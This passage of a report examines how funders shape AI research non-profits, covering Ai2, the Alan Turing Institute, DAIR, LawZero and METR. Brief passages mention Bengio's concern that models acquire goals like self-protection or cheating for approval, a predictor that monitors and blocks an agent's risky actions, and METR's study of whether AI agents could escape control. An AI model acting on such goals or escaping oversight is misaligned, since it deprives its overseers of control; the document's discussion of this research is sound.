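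The fund's other grants suggest its priorities. The University of Washington's *Fund for Science and Technology invests in the UW College* (2025) reports that the fund gave one of the university's colleges $10 million for climate solutions, climate prediction and environmental monitoring. Axios' *Seattle science powerhouses bet big on AI-designed biology* (2026) reports that the fund also supports a nearly $95 million project to design biological molecules that don't exist in nature. About half of that money goes to the Allen Institute, a separate bioscience institute that Allen also founded. The project will run for at least five years, so project funding can still be long-term.

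Lynda Stuart, the fund's first chief executive, left in May 2026, nine months after the launch, and nobody gave a reason. GeekWire reported that the finance and programme chiefs would run the fund until its board found a successor. Ai2 teams writing proposals now can't be sure what the next chief executive will want.

### How proposals move the choice of projects

Suppose Ai2 wants to spend $100 million next year, with $40 million for language models and $20 million each for robotics, climate and health. Under the old arrangement, the funder pays the $100 million and Ai2's board approves how it is divided. If the funder dislikes the language models, it can complain or threaten to cut the whole budget, but that cut would also hurt the climate and health work it values.

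Under the new arrangement, Ai2 submits four proposals, and the fund can reject the one for language models without affecting the three it likes. The board keeps all its legal powers. It can still turn down money for a project that doesn't fit Ai2's purpose, but it can't carry out the language model project without finding $40 million elsewhere. At the end of 2024, Ai2 had $18 million outside its buildings and equipment, which would have paid for less than half of the project and could be spent only once.

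The fund may rarely have to reject anything, because managers who know its preferences will propose what they expect it to accept. A researcher with an unfashionable idea may never get as far as writing a proposal. Needing approval also slows work, since a project like Tülu 3 would have had to wait for the fund's decision or borrow staff from work the fund had already approved.

One argument for the change is that it could strengthen oversight. In Fama and Jensen's account, large donors stop a charity's managers from wasting money, but a donor who gives $100 million or more a year without asking what it is for does little to prevent waste. Proposals would let the fund compare Ai2's plans with cancer research or ocean science. Ai2 might then become more accountable but less independent.

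Jody Allen now chairs the fund's board and also sits on Ai2's board, according to Ai2's *About us*. As a director, she owes Ai2 the usual duty of loyalty, and her seat gives it a sympathetic listener at the fund. But Ai2's other directors would probably find it awkward to defy the fund in front of its chair.

### The exits of 2026

On March 12, 2026, Ai2 announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Hilf told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. "It's really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit," Hilf said. He said the board had to consider whether trying to keep up was the best use of charitable money.

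Hilf is plainly right about the cost. At the rate OpenAI was using up cash in 2026, the fund's entire $3.1 billion would last less than four weeks. But Ai2 had never worked at that scale, and OLMo had been useful without it. Lambert wants clever, medium-sized open models, which cost far less. Hilf's argument justifies staying out of the race with OpenAI and Google, but it doesn't settle how much the board should spend on OLMo, which he said would continue.

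Hilf also said that he and Farhadi had been discussing the move for about six months, so the talks would have begun around September 2025, just after the fund's launch. GeekWire's sources named the new funding process as one cause of the departures, and the timing is consistent with that, though Farhadi may have wanted more processors than any charity could provide.

He joined Microsoft's Superintelligence team later that month. By May at least ten people from Ai2 had gone there, including the chief operating officer, the OLMo co-leader Hanna Hajishirzi and much of the model's core team (GeekWire). Ai2 responded that it had seen "a small number of departures" and that its mission was unchanged. Ten people are only about 5% of the staff, but a loss that small can remove most of a laboratory's ability to train a particular kind of model. Ai2's mission was broad enough to cover its work with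 or without OLMo, so the departures were unlikely to change it.

Money may have played a part too. Ai2 paid well by academic standards, with four senior scientists receiving between about $750,000 and $1 million in 2024. Microsoft hasn't disclosed what it offered. Lambert writes that he came close to taking a job in industry, and he doesn't blame those who did. He left in mid-2026 to work on open models elsewhere. He says it was clear after the release of OLMo 3 that changes were coming, and that he never got another large post-training project started.

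Peter Clark, who has been at Ai2 since the beginning, became interim chief executive, a role he had also held in 2022 and 2023. He was still in the role in September 2026, and Ai2 does not seem to have announced a permanent successor since. Hilf wants someone with scientific depth, experience running a non-profit and a passion for open science, and admits that such people are rare.

### What the NSF and Nvidia specify

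In the same month that the fund launched, Ai2 also won $152 million over five years, with $75 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and $77 million from the chip maker Nvidia. That is about $30 million a year, or a fifth of what Ai2 spent in 2024, although some of it supports research teams at four universities.

According to the NSF's announcement, Ai2 must create a fully open set of models that can handle text, images and other data, trained on scientific literature and designed for American scientists. The models will first be used to discover new materials, predict what proteins do, and work on the "core weaknesses" of today's language models. The government also wants the United States to produce the world's leading open models, a political aim set out in the White House's AI Action Plan.

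These terms leave Ai2 a good deal of choice. It can decide how to design the models, and almost any basic research on language models could count as work on their weaknesses. The terms also require the openness that Ai2 already practised. So a restricted grant from outsiders is protecting Ai2's work on large open models, which its main donor reportedly finds less attractive.

Nvidia probably contributes because it sells processors for training and running models, and it gains if good open models lead more people to do either. Its contribution includes its own hardware and software. The resulting computing cluster, near Austin, Texas, began operating in May 2026 (GeekWire).

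Ai2 said it would spend the funding mainly on computing power (GeekWire), so the salaries of many people who use the cluster will probably have to come from elsewhere, which at Ai2 mostly means the fund. Hajishirzi was one of the project's lead investigators before she went to Microsoft, though she kept her university post. Noah Smith, who leads the project, has stayed. Ai2 expected the first major model about 18 months after the award, in early 2027. The quality of that model will show how badly the departures hurt the project.

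Smaller funders define their projects more narrowly. Google is giving about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in credit for its own cloud, to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for projecting the climate 5 to 50 years ahead (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model*). The Gates Foundation earlier gave $750,952 to improve public understanding of AI (Gates Foundation, 2023, *Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence*). These funders reduce the main donor's power, as Pfeffer and Salancik would expect, but each has chosen the project it pays for, so they add little to the money Ai2 can spend as it likes.

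### Releases before and after

Before the change, Ai2's most prominent releases were general language models: three generations of OLMo and the Tülu 3 work on post-training. It also released Molmo, a family of models that interpret images. From April to November 2026, the lead stories in Ai2's *Newsletter archive* included an agent that uses the web, a model that controls robots, another that predicts how objects will move, a partnership with a cancer institute and the climate project with Google, but not a new general-purpose version of OLMo.

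Ai2 has continued to work on language models on a smaller scale. In October it released new software for training large models, and in November it released a test of how well models keep track of changing facts in long documents (Ai2). On December 1 it published DR Tulu 2, a research agent with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a current model. Lambert thinks fully open recipes for post-training are falling further behind what companies do.

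Some of the new work applies language models to bioscience, one of the fund's three fields. Ai2 has advertised a post, *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology*, for a researcher to combine a model such as OLMo with data on individual brain cells, starting with an atlas of Alzheimer's disease. The project will test whether a model trained on text about biology does better than one trained only on molecular data. This is a research question about language models as well as a medical application, which suggests that researchers can fit some basic work into an applied programme.

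The fund does not explain all of this. Ai2 was already doing applied work in 2024, when it had four environmental teams. The loss of OLMo's core team would have slowed the next version under any funding system. Hilf said in March that Ai2 already had full funding for everything it planned for 2026. If the fund's proposals change the mix of projects, most of the effect should appear from 2027.

Clark's own list of priorities, which Ai2 published in May, still begins with the science of how AI systems behave and how to make them more reliable, followed by tools for scientists, robotics and the environment. He argues that a non-profit has the flexibility to work on problems with no short-term payoff. Ai2 had that flexibility because its annual budget came with few conditions, and non-profit status doesn't guarantee such a budget.

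Ai2 has maintained its openness more consistently than its work on any particular research topic. Ai2 published DR Tulu 2 with its data and code. It also released a robot model, and according to Ai2 (2026), almost no other developer in that field publishes enough for researchers to reproduce the results.

### Which predictions gain support

The prediction that funding determines the research agenda fits the evidence best. A new funder with different priorities arrived while Ai2's legal form stayed the same, and the people who built the flagship language model left within a year. The evidence will be incomplete until the fund has decided on a full year of proposals. Farhadi might also have left anyway because of the price of computing, although that too would reflect dependence on money.

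Ownership seems to affect how openly a laboratory publishes. Ai2 has kept releasing its data and code despite a change of funder and the loss of its chief executive, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind became more secretive once they had products to protect. Ai2 has no such products, and no shareholders who would lose money if it gave its work away. But Allen wanted openness from the start and the NSF now pays for it, so Ai2's non-profit status can explain only part of its openness.

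Ai2's researchers had wide freedom while the annual budget lasted, as Glaeser's account of staff control would lead us to expect, but they lost it when the funding changed. In 2023, OpenAI's employees reversed their board's decision by threatening to leave for Microsoft. Ai2's researchers did leave for Microsoft, and there is no sign that the board or the fund changed their plans to keep them.

The case offers less evidence of weak accountability. Spending more than tripled between 2021 and 2024, after the donor's death, but nothing public suggests that Ai2 wasted the money. Its board at least asked whether competing at the largest scale was worth the cost, which suggests that it was attentive.

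## The Alan Turing Institute: a charity whose main funder is the state

The Alan Turing Institute in London is the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Like Ai2, it is a charity that relies on one main funder, in this case the British government. In July 2025 a minister asked the institute to prioritise defence and national security, and said future funding would depend on it. The trustees had a legal duty to decide for themselves, but about three-quarters of the institute's income came from the government.

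### Who runs the institute and who pays

The government founded the institute in 2015 to study data science, and AI became part of its remit in 2017. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), it is a company limited by guarantee, which means it has members instead of shareholders. The members are the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford and Warwick, University College London, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which distributes government money for research. The institute's legal purpose is to further education in "the fields of data sciences", particularly through research, knowledge exchange and public engagement. Work on hospitals, weather or warships could all fit that purpose, so the trustees decide which to pursue.

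Each founding university can nominate a trustee, but the board makes the final appointment. The board must have at least as many independent trustees as university-nominated ones, and the chair, who is independent, has the casting vote. Kedar Pandya, an EPSRC executive, advises the board but is not a trustee.

The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* shows how much of the institute's income comes from the government:

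| Year to March | Government grants | Government contracts | Total income | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £19.0m | £2.9m | £37.3m | 59% |
| 2022 | £35.0m | £2.7m | £51.1m | 74% |
| 2023 | £32.1m | £5.6m | £52.5m | 72% |
| 2024 | £21.9m | £9.0m | £45.0m | 69% |
| 2025 | £24.2m | £12.9m | £49.0m | 76% |

Donations were only £200,000 in the last of these years. Income from government contracts more than quadrupled over the period, and most of the growth probably came from defence. In 2024-25 the institute's trading subsidiary, which receives the money from its defence and security partnership, took in £14.4 million, compared with a core grant of £17.8 million.

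The core grant is part of a £100 million award from EPSRC for the five years to March 2029. In 2024-25, the institute spent £9.2 million more than it received, and its free reserves of £11.1 million would have covered only about ten weeks of spending.

### A review ends the founders' vetoes

In 2023 EPSRC asked a panel of outside experts whether it should keep funding the institute. The resulting report, EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), praised much of the research but called the governance structure a "hindrance". The founding agreement drew trustees into operational decisions and gave each of them a veto, which slowed change. It also gave great power to five universities that no longer contributed core funding. Researchers elsewhere told the panel they saw the institute as a competitor.

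The panel wanted the institute to be independent of "corporate or other vested interests", with a board on which no member had a veto. It set four conditions for further core funding: new governance, a clearer strategy, a plan for carrying it out and a five-year financial plan. It supported the institute's choice of three "grand challenges", in defence and national security, the environment, and health.

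The institute and its members rewrote the governing documents in February 2024, and EPSRC awarded the £100 million that May. Under the new rules, the independent trustees could outvote the universities with the chair's casting vote. The reform made the board more representative of the country, but it also removed the veto that each university could have used to block a later government demand. The universities might not have used their vetoes, since they rely on the same research councils for grants.

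The panel also asked which existing activities the institute would stop. In the year to March 2025 the institute reviewed more than 100 projects and decided to close, spin out or complete 78 of them. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, wrote that this was no reflection on the quality of the work.

Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* attributes the loss of the 78 projects to the minister's letter of July 2025, but the institute dates the decisions to the previous financial year. In April 2025, three months before the letter, its chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said that only 22 of 104 projects would continue, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. The institute made the cuts to suit its new strategy and meet its funder's conditions, and defence was then only one of three priorities.

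A minister described much the same priorities to the House of Lords in May 2025, listing the institute's four challenges as health, the environment, defence and security, and fundamental AI (Parallel Parliament, *Science and Innovation*, 2025).

### The minister's letter

In early July Peter Kyle, the secretary of state for science and technology, wrote to the institute's chair, Douglas Gurr, asking the institute to "prioritise its defence, national security and sovereign capabilities". Sovereign capabilities are technologies that the UK controls itself. Other work would have to be "reoriented" to support the new focus. Kyle also wanted executives with a relevant background to lead the change.

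*Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* (Villegas, 2025) reports that Kyle acknowledged the institute's independence but argued that its reliance on public money meant it had to deliver value for citizens. He offered to maintain defence and security research funding for three years, place more defence staff in the institute and supply "refreshed high-quality research problems". He supported continued funding for the reforms but warned that the government might review the longer-term arrangement in 2026. Of the £100 million award, £63 million was not due until after March 2026.

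Gurr and Innes replied on August 15. They agreed to "step up" defence work and build closer board-level relationships with the defence and security community, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). They promised to continue work on health and the environment "where this work can support the government's missions" and the interests of private and philanthropic funders. The board also asked Blythe Crawford, a former air commodore, to advise on the institute's role in defence.

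### Complaints, a resignation and a second review

The institute's staff were unhappy well before Kyle's letter. At the end of 2024, 93 of them signed a letter saying they had no confidence in its leaders. According to Westminster Brief's *Science and Innovation*, a peer told the Lords that the chief technology officer and three of the four directors of science and innovation had resigned by May 2025.

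In August some staff complained to the Charity Commission about the institute's governance and culture, accusing its leaders of misusing public funds and failing to deliver on its mission. Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025) reported that around 50 of more than 400 employees had recently learned they might lose their jobs. An earlier complaint had gone to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that includes EPSRC. UKRI passed it to the institute on the grounds that the institute was an independent legal entity. The institute said that an independent investigation of that complaint had found no concerns.

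Innes resigned on August 27, less than two weeks after agreeing to Kyle's request. She said her work on the new strategy was concluding and it was the right time for new leadership. Both the minister and many of her staff had wanted a change of leadership, so it is hard to say whose pressure mattered more. By early September the Commission had opened a regulatory compliance case, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025).

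In March 2026 the Commission gave the trustees formal guidance reminding them of their legal duties, according to JawaPos' *Institut AI Unggulan Inggris Didesak Reformasi Strategis Usai Dinilai Kurang Efektif* (2026), an Indonesian summary of a Guardian report. The guidance was more than the staff had obtained from UKRI, but it doesn't show that the trustees had broken those duties.

UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, published in April, praised the institute's scientific excellence but concluded that its strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". The panel recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. It also wanted stakeholders on the board, a value-for-money framework agreed with EPSRC, and the return of external scientific advice. UKRI promised to help the institute write a plan by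 September 2026, which independent assessors would then examine.

By then the institute had chosen a new chief executive, George Williamson, who had worked on national security in government, the background Kyle had asked for in his letter less than a year earlier. Gurr left that month to become permanent chair of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority.

Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported on November 30 that a midterm review had found "positive progress" and judged the institute to be on the right trajectory. This is good for taxpayers and probably for the institute's next grant, but value for money is a separate question from whether the trustees or the government should choose the research.

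### How far trustees may follow a funder

No statute expressly requires a charity to be independent. Roberts explains in *Enshrining the independence principle* that the law nonetheless recognises the principle, which runs through much of the Charity Commission's guidance. The fullest account is the Commission's *The Independence of Charities from the State*, which summarises how the regulator understands the law.

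The Charity Commission accepts that the government may found a charity, even to help with the government's own work. But the charity must exist to carry out its charitable purpose, not to implement government policy or follow government directions. If an organisation necessarily depends on government money and the funding terms let officials decide what it does and for whom, the Commission may conclude that it was never a charity. Or it may decide that the organisation is a charity but its trustees are running it badly, and step in to correct them.

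Trustees may accept a government grant if the agreement does not require the charity simply to implement the government's policies, does not surrender the trustees' discretion, and has terms that match how they want to use that discretion. The Commission concedes that government funders usually have the stronger bargaining position and that nobody can expect them to give a charity complete freedom.

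The terms can still be quite detailed. Suppose the Ministry of Defence offers the institute £5 million to build software that protects water companies from hackers. The trustees can study the proposal, conclude that it is a good way to advance data science, and accept it. Now suppose the ministry offers the same £5 million but will name a new research problem every six months. The trustees would be handing future decisions to officials with no duty to the charity. The Commission regards that as a surrender of discretion, even if every problem falls within data science.

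If the institute can turn down the "research problems" Kyle has offered, it has kept its discretion. But the right to refuse may mean little in practice if refusing a problem would put its core grant at risk.

His letter was a request, not a funding agreement, and the trustees could lawfully have refused it. They could also lawfully agree to it, but only for the charity's sake and not just because a minister wanted it. They might have judged, for example, that security research was the best use of the institute's skills, or that losing the grant would damage its educational purpose more than a change of subject would.

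The reply to Kyle explains the trustees' reasons poorly. Gurr and Innes wrote that it was their "duty" as the national institute to help protect the country, but the charity's legal purpose is education. Their test for keeping health and environment work referred to the government's missions and funders' interests, but not to the charity's purpose. The trustees may have had better reasons than these, since a public letter to a minister is not a record of what the board discussed.

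Some security research also has to stay secret, which is harder to reconcile with a purpose that includes knowledge exchange and public engagement. The institute does publish some of its security work, including guides to testing AI systems by simulating attacks on them.

UKRI recommended a value-for-money framework, which is the kind of monitoring that the Charity Commission considers legitimate. Its recommendation to have stakeholders on the board is more legally delicate, because a funder cannot properly insist on appointing a trustee to protect its interests. A trustee from a defence ministry would also have a conflict of interest whenever the board discussed the ministry's contracts.

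The Commission also objects to terms that entitle a public authority to send an observer to every trustees' meeting, because trustees must be able to talk in confidence. Pandya's position comes close to this because he advises the board and also signed off the 2023 review on EPSRC's behalf. His role is compatible with the guidance as long as the board invites him to meetings and can ask him to leave.

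The trustees can adopt a single mission centred on security without changing the charity's legal purpose, as long as the work still advances education in data science. But if EPSRC made that mission a condition of the core grant, core funding would be almost the same as a restricted grant. The government already bought defence research through contracts, but Kyle also wanted defence to come first in the institute's own programme, including work that the board would otherwise have chosen.

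### The government's case and the staff's

The government's case begins with how the institute spent its money. The 2023 panel and UKRI's auditors both struggled to work out how it had used its core funding. Its total spending in 2024-25, including rent and administration, averaged about £560,000 for each of 104 projects. Some of the research duplicated work at universities. Tony Blair and William Hague had already proposed winding the institute down because it had not kept the UK at the cutting edge of AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024). UnHerd (2025) argued that the institute had failed to prepare the government for major developments in the technology.

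Defence research also suits a national institute better than many other subjects. It needs secure data and long relationships with the military and intelligence agencies, which the institute already had and most universities lack. Unlike the trustees, who answer to no elected official, ministers answer to voters for how they spend public money. The government paid for three-quarters of the institute's work, so it would arguably be neglecting its job if it had no view about what the institute studied.

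The staff argue first that the institute had been promised stability. Independent experts had endorsed its three challenges, and the then Conservative government had agreed to fund it for five years. Fourteen months later, a minister in the new Labour government asked for different priorities. The 2023 panel had warned that funding the institute one year at a time discouraged long-term projects, and the threat of an early review brought back much of that uncertainty. A narrower programme also needs experienced people to run it, and several of the most senior staff had left.

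When employees raised concerns, UKRI and ministers answered that the institute was independent and should deal with them itself, but that independence did not stop the government when it wanted a different research programme. The institute also advises the government on AI, and its advice is worth less if the government can choose the institute's subjects and influence the choice of its leaders. In Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, Timothy Clement-Jones, a peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, accepted that a focus on defence was not "inherently problematic" but objected to using it as "cover for broader institutional failure".

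Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Many of the complainants' jobs were at risk, and the government had just promised its NATO allies that it would raise defence spending.

The evidence of weak focus is convincing, but it justifies doing fewer things, not choosing defence in particular. The institute had already agreed to narrow its work before Kyle's letter. The staff's complaint about management is also separate from defence, since their letter of no confidence came about seven months before his. Their argument about process is stronger. A new government may change its priorities, but the institute cannot plan long projects if each change of government can reopen a five-year agreement.

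### What remains of health and the environment

Several projects in both fields were still running when the trustees signed the annual report in December 2025. The main health project builds digital copies of patients' hearts so that doctors can predict how a treatment will work. Its researchers had automated the process and applied it to more than 55,000 people in UK Biobank, a large medical database. They had also used over 3,800 digital hearts to study how age, sex and obesity affect the heart's electrical properties. A separate partnership with the drug company Roche investigates why patients respond differently to the same treatment.

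One part of the environmental work covered forecasting, and the other aimed to cut emissions from shipping, manufacturing and infrastructure. The forecasting work included FastNet, a weather model the institute is developing with the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, and IceNet, which predicts Arctic sea ice. The institute also supported Aardvark, a University of Cambridge system that forecasts the weather up to ten days ahead and runs on a desktop computer.

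The most prominent of these projects have an outside partner, such as Roche or the Met Office, with its own reason to want the results. They meet the test in the reply to Kyle, although the institute had probably chosen them before he wrote. A researcher with an equally good idea but no such partner would have had a harder time. The previous year's highlights, in the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023–24*, included artificial financial data, which banks can share with less risk to their customers' privacy, and a tool that helps governments decide where to spend money. Neither has a mission of its own in the new programme.

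In September 2025 a minister still listed climate and healthcare alongside defence among the institute's purposes, according to Westminster Brief's *Open Artificial Intelligence Service*. After UKRI's review in April 2026, JawaPos reported that climate and healthcare had become lower priorities. Projects that serve a public body or bring in private money look safest. Weather forecasting could also count as national resilience, part of the mission UKRI recommended, but that argument is harder to make for digital hearts.

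New private money has not necessarily made the institute more independent of government priorities. In January 2026 Meta gave it $1 million for fellows to build AI tools for public services, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute fellowship programme boosted by $1m from Meta*. Kyle had wanted the institute to depend less on government funding, starting in 2026-27, but this donation pays for work that the government already wanted.

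### Which predictions the case supports

The prediction that funders control the agenda has strong support here. The Institute agreed to change its priorities within six weeks of a letter from its main funder, although its legal purpose had not changed and its trustees were largely the same. Pfeffer and Salancik would have expected this of an organisation with small reserves and no other donor able to replace its core grant. Although the grant was core funding, the trustees still had to consider whether they would receive all of the current award and what would happen after it ended.

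The non-profit form had a modest effect. Kyle had to persuade the trustees, whereas he could have given orders to a laboratory inside his own department. Charity law also let the staff complain to a regulator, the Charity Commission, which did respond. But the Commission checks the trustees' reasons for a decision rather than the decision itself, and a board can nearly always find a reason connected with a purpose as broad as data science.

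There is some evidence of weak accountability. The institute ran more than 100 projects without a clear account of what its core funding had achieved, and this changed only after an outside review. The board closed most of the projects under pressure from the funder. That fits Fama and Jensen's view that large donors stop a charity from wasting money, though this donor also later influenced what the charity studied.

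Staff control may explain why the institute had so many projects, since academics from the founding universities could each have pursued their own interests. It does not explain the later move towards defence, which continued despite the resignations and complaints. Unlike OpenAI's employees in 2023, the Turing's staff had no rival employer ready to hire them all.

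## Small non-profits founded to be independent of AI companies

Researchers who wanted to be independent of the large AI companies founded several small non-profits. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) studies the harm AI does to people with little power, LawZero is trying to build a safer kind of AI, and METR and Epoch AI measure what the companies' models can do. None of them has shareholders, but they all need donors, and METR and Epoch AI have also needed help from the companies whose models they measure.

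### DAIR and its foundations

Timnit Gebru founded DAIR in December 2021, a year after Google ended her employment in a dispute over a paper on large language models. According to DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute*, she wanted to work outside the systems that "incentivize profit over ethics and individual well-being". The MacArthur Foundation, one of DAIR's first funders, describes a need for places where researchers can set the agenda in *New Institute to Focus on Community-Rooted AI Research*. Glaeser thought that staff gradually take over a non-profit's agenda, whereas DAIR intended its staff to control the agenda from the start.

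DAIR started as a project of the non-profit Code for Science and Society and intended to incorporate separately later. This arrangement let it accept grants immediately and made the host's board legally responsible for the money. DAIR's own advisers, who included the internet scholar Safiya Noble, had no such duty.

DAIR opened with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center (SiliconANGLE, 2021). That would have paid four of Ai2's senior scientists for about a year. Some of the gifts were small, such as the one of nearly $200,000 announced in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022).

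None of these funders sells AI systems, but Gebru did not think that made DAIR safe. She wrote in The Guardian that the technology leaders who push out people like her also control big philanthropy and the government's research agenda. If she antagonised a funder, her colleagues could lose their jobs too. Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR* (2021) reported that DAIR therefore planned to earn more of its income from consulting on AI ethics. But consulting clients also have power over an institute, and they usually choose the question it studies.

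DAIR's first research fellow, Raesetje Sefala, used images taken from above to study segregation in South African neighbourhoods. In one region with many poor residents, the analysis suggested that most of the vacant land had become housing for wealthy people between 2011 and 2017. The research has no obvious commercial use, but DAIR adopted it after it had begun, since Code for Science and Society was already calling it recent work when DAIR launched. The later Data Workers' Inquiry, which DAIR ran with partners in Germany, is better evidence that independence affects what gets studied. In it, people who label data and moderate content for technology companies investigated their own workplaces, which those companies had an obvious reason not to fund.

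Gebru was still running DAIR in 2025. The institute has stayed small and its research has needed little computing power, so it has avoided the expense that led OpenAI to seek investors.

### LawZero and an AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, launched LawZero in June 2025 with just over 15 researchers. LawZero (2025) said it chose the non-profit form to be "insulated from market and government pressures".

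Its main project is Scientist AI. An ordinary language model learns to predict what a person would write next, and then to give answers that people rate highly. Bengio thinks both stages give the model goals that nobody chose, such as protecting itself or winning approval by cheating. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he explained that he wants to train a model to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. The training text would be mostly the same, but with labels that separate established facts from things people have said. If a thousand people write online that the earth is flat, the model should conclude that they wrote it, and look for the reason.

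A model of this kind could check the actions of another AI. Suppose a company blocks any action by its AI agent that has more than a 1% chance of destroying something irreplaceable. If the agent is about to delete some files and the predictor estimates that chance at 3%, the company blocks the deletion. The predictor only has to supply the estimate, so it needs no goals of its own. Bengio has since set out a formal safety argument in the paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which his website summarises. The argument holds only if the training meets certain conditions, and critics doubt that real training would meet them.

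Bengio gives two commercial reasons why companies neglect this approach. The first is that customers want agents that do work for them. "That's where they can make the fast buck," he said at Davos in 2025 (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). The second is that the leading companies are so afraid of falling behind that they focus entirely on small changes to their current method. They have the money to try a different one, but doing so would take people away from the next model.

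Wiblin was sceptical because Bengio also says that Scientist AI might turn out more capable than today's models, which a company seeking profit should want. Bengio replied that the companies did not really understand the idea because he had not yet published the mathematics. That is a fair explanation, but it weakens his case against commercial pressure, since a company can overlook an unpublished proof without putting money ahead of safety. Bengio also found Wiblin's suggestion plausible that a company losing the present race might gamble on a new method.

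LawZero has no shareholders to demand changes, but it too has had to adjust to the AI race. By 2026 Bengio had extended his design to agents, partly because of the demand for them. In November he told CBS News, in *We're racing towards huge dangers*, that LawZero had moved to shorter-term goals because he now expected things to go wrong sooner.

### Two governments and six days of computing

LawZero appointed its board in January 2026, seven months after its launch. According to LawZero (2026), Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, chairs the board. The other members were Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, a former head of Rolls-Royce, the head of the Montreal institute where LawZero began, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic's trust also appointed as a trustee that month. Bengio wants the board to help decide whom LawZero works with and how it shares its results,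 so that nobody can turn the results into "a tool of domination". The board also oversees fundraising and the search for computing power.

LawZero's first donors included the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving. LawZero had about $30 million at its launch and more than $35 million after a grant from the Gates Foundation, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. It now also lists Nvidia, which sells processors to the companies LawZero criticises, as a supporter.

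In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million. Canada's part is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million, according to TVN24's Polish-language report *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. Bengio puts the total at more than US$200 million. If all of it arrives, the two governments will have supplied about 85% of what LawZero has raised, a larger share than the British government's at the Turing Institute. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* also reports that LawZero chose its legal form partly to escape government pressure.

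Both governments want something in return. Canada's minister for AI said the money would help to build AI "safely, responsibly, and on Canadian terms". LawZero will open an office in Berlin and put its computers in Canada, with Canadian partners (LawZero, 2026). These conditions affect where the work happens, and neither government has publicly asked LawZero to change its research. Relying on two funders of similar size is also less risky than relying on one, though losing either would seriously harm LawZero.

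LawZero has not said how much of the $200 million it will spend on computing. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that at least $5.9 billion of this went on training, research and internal use, or about $33 million a day. If LawZero spent the whole $200 million on processors, it would match six days of this spending, and everything LawZero had raised before then would match one day.

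A full-scale model would cost billions, which Bengio hopes to get from governments, philanthropists or companies. LawZero can still learn a lot with less money. It plans to train small models by its own method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It will also adapt existing models whose weights are public. Adapting them loses the mathematical guarantees, but could soon show whether a model can become more honest without becoming less capable.

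### Bengio's appeal to company staff

In an open letter published in the newsletter Transformer on October 8, Bengio (2026) told employees of the leading AI companies that if they truly put safety first, it was time to leave. He conceded that they have information and resources that outsiders lack, but in his view their safety work does not slow the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' aim of making the next model easier to ship. He thinks many stay because they want to keep doing work they love, which is why he once ignored warnings about his own research. He wrote that shareholders, the profit motive and the race constrain the chief executives, whereas LawZero and similar organisations "answer to no shareholders".

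LawZero is hiring, so Bengio has an interest in employees accepting his proposal. In the letter, he only briefly addresses its main drawback. If the most worried employees leave, less worried colleagues will decide how carefully to test the next model. In 2023, OpenAI's staff got their way by threatening to leave together. People who resign one at a time have much less power, though they may be very useful where they go next.

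Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team a few weeks earlier to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) blames competition for making every leading company spend too little on safety. This complaint differs slightly from Bengio's. Shareholders make competition worse, but a non-profit trying to keep up with Anthropic would also fall behind if it slowed down.

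### METR's need for access

METR tests whether AI systems could do dangerous things without human help. Beth Barnes started it inside another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and it became a separate organisation in 2023. It stays independent, much as an auditor does, so that companies, governments and the public can trust its results, including unwelcome ones.

METR is funded by donations. Longterm Wiki, an AI-generated reference site, puts the amount at $17 million. That matches an award METR received in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a donor group convened by the conference organiser TED.

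METR's best-known study measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the longest ones that AI agents can complete. METR's *Why donate?* reports that the length of those tasks doubled about every seven months over six years. At that rate, if agents can complete one-hour tasks today, they would complete eleven-hour tasks in two years. METR has also published a Frontier Risk Report on whether AI agents working inside AI companies could escape control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in it.

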